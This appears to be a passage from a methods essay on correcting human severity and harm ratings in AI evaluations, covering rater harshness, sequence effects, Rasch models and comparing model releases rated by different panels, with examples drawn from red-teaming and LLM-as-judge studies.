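Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, asked 17 people to rate the harmfulness of four models' replies to adversarial prompts and obtained an alpha of about 0.80. This is good evidence that the raters shared a standard, but it doesn't show whether 17 other people, or the same 17 a year later, would apply that standard.

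Agreement with human raters can also favour the wrong judge when an output has several defensible ratings. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, compared eight language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. Researchers usually require raters to choose one answer, then select the judge that agrees with them most. On a task about toxic comments, this method ranked Claude Sonnet 3.5 first and Mistral Small second to last. When raters could mark every answer they considered reasonable, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's.

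The reversal arose because people and models settle unclear cases differently when they have to choose one answer. The better ranking depends on accepting the marked sets as the standard, but severity ratings have the same problem. A reviewer who thinks the deletion could be a 4 or a 6, depending on what "tidy" permitted, has to enter a single number that doesn't record the doubt. Letting reviewers enter a range for a sample of outputs would show how often the instructions allow more than one rating.

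### A regression for ordinary ratings

A team that planted nothing can still look for sequence effects in ordinary ratings, provided the order was random. It can adapt the regression that Huang and colleagues used for faces, with a term for each output and each rater:

r_jt = s_i + h_j + β1 × r_j,t−1 + β2 × B_j,t−1 + e_jt

Here r_jt is the rating that rater *j* gives at position *t*, s_i is the severity of the output at that position, and h_j is the rater's harshness. The rater's previous rating is r_j,t−1, the benchmark severity of the previous output is B_j,t−1, and the random error is e_jt.

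The output term adjusts for runs of severe outputs, and the rater term adjusts for people who score high throughout. β1 measures how a rating changes with the rater's previous score when the previous outputs were equally severe. β2 measures how it changes with the previous output's severity when the previous scores were the same. A negative β2 suggests contrast with the previous output itself, rather than with the score it received.

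Leaving out the rater term can produce both effects from nothing. In the planted example, harshness accounted for 1.0 of a variance of 3.24. Suppose nothing a rater has seen or entered influences her next score. A harsh rater's previous score is still higher than its output's benchmark, and so is her current one. A regression without h_j would then give

β1 = 1.0 / 3.24 ≈ 0.31

and a β2 of about −0.31. An analyst could mistake this for a pull towards the previous rating and a push away from the previous output. Huang and colleagues avoided the error by fitting a separate regression for each participant, so that the constant absorbed her harshness.

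The rater term biases β1 downward when each person gives few ratings. It compares every rating with the rater's own average, so if one rating is above that average, the others must on balance be below it. The bias is about −0.02 with 60 ratings per person and about −0.1 with ten, so assimilation can look like contrast in a short session.

The correlation between previous ratings and previous outputs also makes the coefficients less precise. Huang and colleagues cite a study of price estimates in which this correlation multiplied the variance of a coefficient by at most 3.03. They consider that acceptable, but at that maximum the analyst needs about three times as many ratings for the same precision.

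### Raters whose standards drift

A statistical term for each rater adjusts for stable harshness, but not for drift between periods of strict and generous rating, which could also explain the results for faces. In *A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion*, simulated decision-makers' earlier choices seemed to influence their later ones, but random variation in their standard had produced the whole pattern.

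One proposed correction uses the fact that a later event can't affect an earlier one. *Limitations of a proposed correction for slow drifts in decision criterion* (2022) explains that the analyst measures how strongly a trial seems to affect the trial before it, and subtracts this from its apparent effect on the trial after it. The correction recovered the true influence of past choices in simulated data, but it would be risky with severity ratings. If each rating really affects the next with a coefficient of 0.2, regressing each rating on the one after it would also give about 0.2, because correlation is the same in both directions. The subtraction would then remove a real effect.

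Correlated answers can also exaggerate the influence of items further back. In *Investigating the effect of response autocorrelation on n-back analyses of serial dependence*, people reproduced the angle of a pattern. Their answers seemed to depend on those they had given two trials earlier, with a coefficient of 0.90. After the researchers allowed for the correlation between successive answers, the coefficient fell to 0.42 and was no longer significant.

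A simpler analysis is safer if the order was random. The analyst leaves out the previous rating and keeps only the previous output's benchmark severity. Because the order was random, that severity is unrelated to the rater's mood, and drift can't bias the coefficient. The coefficient estimates the total effect of the previous output, including any effect through the previous rating. It doesn't explain the mechanism, but it is the right figure to use for a correction. If it is close to zero, as with the faces, previous outputs have not moved the scores much on average.

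Zhao and colleagues applied a related regression to 146,727 scores that 88 raters gave to 67,500 English essays in a Chinese examination. The regression included terms for the essay, the rater, and the share of high scores among the rater's previous nine. Four high scores among those nine, rather than one, were associated with a next score 0.59 points higher on the 20-point scale. Computers had distributed the essays at random, so runs of good essays don't explain the result. Periods of leniency could contribute, because the regression used the raters' own past scores and had no term for the quality of the essays that received them. But the errors in neighbouring scores appeared to be independent, which makes large drifts in leniency less likely.

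The size of the effect varied widely between raters. Going from no high scores to nine raised the next score by 0.06 points for the least affected rater and 4.5 points for the most affected, and more experienced raters tended to be less affected. If reviewers of anomalies vary this much, subtracting the panel's average effect would undercorrect some reviewers' scores and overcorrect others'.

### Regressions for yes-or-no flags

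For a yes-or-no flag, the same terms can predict the log odds of a "yes" instead of a score. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (Li and Ding, 2026) used such a model for three LLM judges, each of which accepted or rejected the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals after a rejection and 66.6% after an acceptance, a difference of 6.4 points (95% interval 3.9 to 8.9). The statistical model also had terms for the first position in a batch and for batches in which the judge was unusually strict.

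Li and Ding then checked the model against 100 new batches. They measured how often a judge repeated or changed its answer up to three proposals later, and 34 of 36 observed rates fell within the model's 95% prediction intervals. The same check would be useful with human raters, because a regression can fit old ratings well and still predict new ones badly. Li and Ding calculated margins of error by resampling whole batches instead of single ratings, since ratings in a batch depend on one another. With human ratings, the analyst should resample raters.

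Average flag rates can be misleading. Context changes the answers for borderline outputs most: a shift of 0.5 in the log odds raises a 50% chance of a flag to 62%, but a 98% chance only to 99%. Even without a shift, groups with the same average log odds can have different shares of flags. If every output from one agent has log odds of 2, reviewers flag 88% of them. If half of another agent's outputs have log odds of 0 and half have 4, reviewers flag 74%, and using more random orders won't remove the difference.

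Whether the gap is an error depends on the question. A team that wants to know how many flags to expect should compare 88% with 74%, but one that wants the average on the underlying scale should compare the fitted values, as Li and Ding recommend. Under their model, randomly shuffling the items and averaging the ratings was adequate for finding the single best item, if that item was clearly better than the next one.

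They also replaced random shuffling, which balances position and neighbours only on average, with a Williams design, which balances both exactly. For outputs A, B, C and D, the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB put each output once in every position and once directly after every other output. The design is easiest to use with small batches, because a complete set needs as many orders as there are outputs.

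### The many-facet Rasch model

Examination boards have long had to compare students whose essays went to different raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied one of their methods, the many-facet Rasch model, to summaries written by language models. It expresses a rating as the combined result of the output, the question and the rater:

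ln(P_nijk / P_nij(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − ρ_j − τ_jk

P_nijk is the probability that rater *j* gives output *n* the score *k* on question *i*, so the left side is the log odds of *k* against the score just below it. θ_n is the quality of the output, δ_i is how hard it is to score well on the question, and ρ_j is the rater's strictness. The thresholds τ_jk describe how she uses each step of the scale, such as whether she avoids both ends.

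With θ_n = 1 and the other terms at zero, the log odds are 1, and the rater chooses the higher of two neighbouring scores over the lower 73% of the time. For a stricter rater with ρ_j = 1, the log odds are 0, and she chooses the higher score 50% of the time. The analyst estimates all the terms together from many ratings. On a severity form, a harsh rater gives higher scores, so the analyst would add her harshness instead of subtracting it.

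The data came from an OpenAI project that compared 19 sources of news summaries, including language models, human writers and the first three sentences of the article. Fifteen trained raters gave 6,312 sets of scores from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Agreement was modest, with weighted kappa (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance) ranging from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy.

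T5 had the highest average score among the language models. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback scored higher than both T5 and the summaries written by people. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the change to strict raters. One of these raters, who also kept to the middle of the scale, had scored many summaries from one of the two models.

This explanation is hard to reconcile with how the project collected its ratings. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a strict rater should have lowered every source's average about equally. The analysts also fitted the model to each source separately, so zero may not mean the same thing in every fit. One of the human-feedback models had already risen to second place in an analysis with no rater terms. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe the results as a proof of concept. The results are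 better evidence that the choice of method can change a ranking than that the new ranking is right.

The model needs some overlap in the outputs that raters score. If one group scores only the old release and another only the new one, no comparison can separate how harshly each group rates from how severe each release's anomalies are. The eight outputs that all 20 raters see in the earlier protocol provide this overlap.

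Even with full overlap, the model can't detect a shift that all raters share. Suppose a severe batch makes everyone stricter by an amount *c* on the quality scale. Then

θ_n − (ρ_j + c) = (θ_n − c) − ρ_j

The model fits the ratings equally well whether all the raters are stricter or all the outputs are worse. It measures each rater against the others, so it leaves the ρ values unchanged and lowers its quality estimate for every output.

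To correct for context, the analyst has to add a term for it, such as κ_b for batch *b*:

ln(P_nijbk / P_nijb(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − ρ_j − κ_b − τ_jk

This works only if some outputs appear in more than one batch, or if the team assigned outputs to batches at random. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried to add a term for the source of the summary but could not estimate it, probably because each summary has only one source, so a good source looks the same as a set of good summaries. A term for the agent's release would fail in the same way.

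### Correcting scores with repeated outputs

The team mixes unmarked outputs with known benchmark severities into the queue and compares their new ratings with the benchmarks. This comparison can reveal a shared shift in the ratings and help to correct it. These outputs need a score from outside the context under test, unlike the protocol's hidden repeats, which measure each rater's consistency.

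Suppose outputs with benchmark severities of 2, 5 and 8 get average ratings of 1.5, 5.0 and 8.5. The ratings rise by 7 points while the benchmarks rise by 6, so

rating = 5 + (7/6) × (severity − 5)

Solving for severity gives

severity = 5 + (6/7) × (rating − 5)

Another output with an average rating of 7.3 then has a corrected severity of 5 + (6/7) × 2.3, or about 7.0. Subtracting a constant would have left the 7.3 unchanged, because the three ratings and the three benchmarks both average 5, which makes the constant zero.

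These ratings show the pattern described in the claim about small and large anomalies, but a stretched scale can also produce that pattern. The correction works in either case because it doesn't depend on why the ratings shifted. It adjusts severity ratings in the way that log-odds recalibration adjusts probabilities.

Three outputs are too few, because any error in one rating changes the slope of the line. If 20 different people rate each of the three outputs with a standard deviation of 1.8, the 95% interval for the slope is about 0.98 to 1.35, which includes 1, so there might be nothing to correct. With 80 people per output, the interval is 1.07 to 1.26. Ten or more repeated outputs, spread over the whole scale and over different kinds of fault, would help more than additional ratings of the same three.

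The team should test the line on outputs left out when fitting it. If the corrected ratings of those outputs are no closer to their benchmarks than the raw ratings, the correction has only added noise.

There is some evidence that correcting ratings after they are collected can work. Mozer, Pashler and colleagues (2010), in *Improving Human Judgments by Decontaminating Sequential Dependencies*, built models that remove the influence of earlier items from ratings. In two experiments on estimating length, where the right answers were known, the models reduced the error in people's judgements by over 20%. Severity can't be measured directly as length can, so a correction for anomaly ratings can be only as good as its benchmark.

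### Comparing releases with different panels

A change in raters' standards does the most damage to comparisons across releases, because a new release usually comes with new raters. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) compared releases on a large scale in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*. They sent 726 adversarial prompts, half of them with images, to four models and later to each model's successor. People rated the harm in the replies from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful). In the first phase, 17 raters gave 47,408 ratings, and in the second, 12 raters gave 34,848.

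The study took several precautions against changing standards. It kept the same prompts and the same rating scale, which had a short description of each level. Raters did not know which model had written a reply. The statistical analysis allowed for differences between raters and between prompts.

But the phases seem to have shared no raters, since one of the analyses lists 29 participants, which is 17 plus 12. The ratings of the four older models add up to exactly 47,408, so the second panel did not rerate any replies from the first phase either. Therefore, nothing links the two panels' use of the scale.

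The rater terms deal with part of this problem. They allow for the chance that one panel happened to contain harsher people. Raters' harshness had a standard deviation of 0.60 on the log-odds scale, so the average harshness of 17 people and 12 others would differ by chance with a standard deviation of

0.60 × √(1/17 + 1/12) ≈ 0.23

This is close to the standard errors of 0.23 to 0.24 that Ford and colleagues report for the newer models, compared with 0.06 to 0.07 for the older ones. The calculation assumes that both panels came from the same population and worked under the same conditions. It does not account for a shift shared by the whole second panel.

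Such a shift is plausible. "Extremely harmful" made up 10.6% of the ratings in the first phase and 6.3% in the second. If the second set of replies really was less extreme, range–frequency theory predicts that raters would spread the scale over a narrower range of harm and give middling replies higher scores.

The table shows why this matters. It uses the published rating counts because some success rates in the paper's text differ from those in its appendix.

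| Family | Ratings of 2 or more, older model | Ratings of 2 or more, newer model | Ratings of 3 or more, older model | Ratings of 3 or more, newer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 19.2% | 26.6% | 15.2% | 12.7% |
| Claude | 10.7% | 19.1% | 5.7% | 8.2% |
| Pixtral | 62.4% | 54.9% | 53.4% | 43.4% |
| Qwen | 38.6% | 33.9% | 30.9% | 26.9% |

Ford and colleagues conclude that the newer GPT and Claude models are more vulnerable. For GPT, the conclusion depends on where raters drew the line between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful". Ratings of 2 ("mildly harmful") rose from 4.0% to 13.9%, while the share of ratings of 3 or more fell. Raters also disagreed most often about that line. If the second panel was slightly more likely to call a reply mildly harmful, the apparent increase in vulnerability could come from the raters.

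The difference could also come from the model. GPT-4o refused outright in 63% of ratings and GPT-5 in 0.4%, so the second panel had far more answers to judge, and some may have deserved a 2. We can't tell from the ratings which explanation is right. For Claude, both shares rose, so a small change at the bottom of the scale explains the result less fully.

Some comparisons hold even if the raters' standard changed between panels. On the log-odds scale, the harm in replies to prompts with images rose by 1.42 from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and fell by 0.79 from Pixtral 12B to Pixtral Large. If the second panel had been harsher by 1.0 throughout, the true changes would be a rise of 0.42 and a fall of 1.79. The difference between the two families' changes is 2.21 either way. So the data are stronger evidence that GPT became more vulnerable relative to Pixtral than that it became more vulnerable in absolute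 terms. These estimates still need some caution because the fitting procedure had not fully converged.

The researchers could have linked the ratings from the two phases by mixing 150 first-phase replies, chosen to cover all five levels, into the second panel's queue. In the folder agent's case, suppose the repeated outputs averaged 4.0 last year and 4.6 this year, with a similar rise at every level of severity. If the new release averages 4.9 this year, that is equivalent to 4.3 on last year's scale. If the old release had averaged 4.5, a team without the repeated outputs would compare 4.9 with 4.5 and report a decline instead of an improvement.

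### When correction fails

No formula can recover distinctions that the raters did not record. If outputs with benchmarks of 8, 9 and 10 all get a 10, a rating of 10 could mean any of the three. A similar loss occurs when reviewers rely heavily on a judge's score. If they give it a weight of 0.8, the analyst can estimate the reviewers' own opinion by subtracting the judge's share from the rating and dividing the rest by 0.2. But this multiplies any error in the rating by five, so a rounding error of half a point becomes 2.5 points.

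Correction also fails when the context affects some faults more than others. A batch with many file deletions may make another deletion seem routine without changing how raters see a leaked password. A line fitted to ratings of repeated deletions would then give the wrong correction for the leak. The correction may also be wrong for outputs more severe than any of the repeated ones, because the relationship may not stay linear beyond the range they cover.

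Repeated outputs can also fail to reveal a shift in ratings, either because the benchmark scores come from people who read the same severe batch or because raters remember their earlier scores.

Anomalies that nobody flagged have no severity score to correct. Surprise ratings can't be corrected this way either, because they have no benchmark and an output is less surprising the second time a rater sees it.

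In these cases, the team should collect new ratings under better conditions or limit its claims, for instance to a comparison of two agents whose outputs were rated in the same mixed queue.

### What to disclose

Readers of a rating study can't judge a correction from the corrected scores alone. The table lists what they need.

| Disclose | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The exact question, scale labels, reference examples and instructions for unclear cases | Different instructions can produce different ratings of the same output |
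| What raters knew about the model, and whether they saw a judge's score | Either can act as an anchor |
| The mix of outputs in each batch and how the team ordered them | Readers can see which context effects are possible |
| The number of raters, and how many raters and outputs the batches or releases share | Without overlap, harshness and severity are inseparable |
| The result of any planted test, with its interval | A non-significant difference may still allow a large effect |
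| The full distribution of ratings for each release | Readers can try a different cut-off |
| Raw and corrected scores, the formula and the source of the benchmark | Readers can see how far the conclusion depends on the correction |

Readers also need the distribution of ratings to interpret agreement. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Ford and colleagues report that raters agreed exactly 71% of the time but had an alpha of only 0.36. About 81% of the ratings were 1s, and alpha tends to be low when ratings vary so little. Another statistic, designed for such lopsided ratings, was 0.96. Depending on which figure they saw, readers could conclude that the raters agreed poorly or almost perfectly.

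The team should choose its correction and cut-off before it knows which release those choices favour, and state that it did. If it tried several corrections, it should report the comparison under each. If the new release looks better under one reasonable correction and worse under another, the ratings don't establish that it improved.
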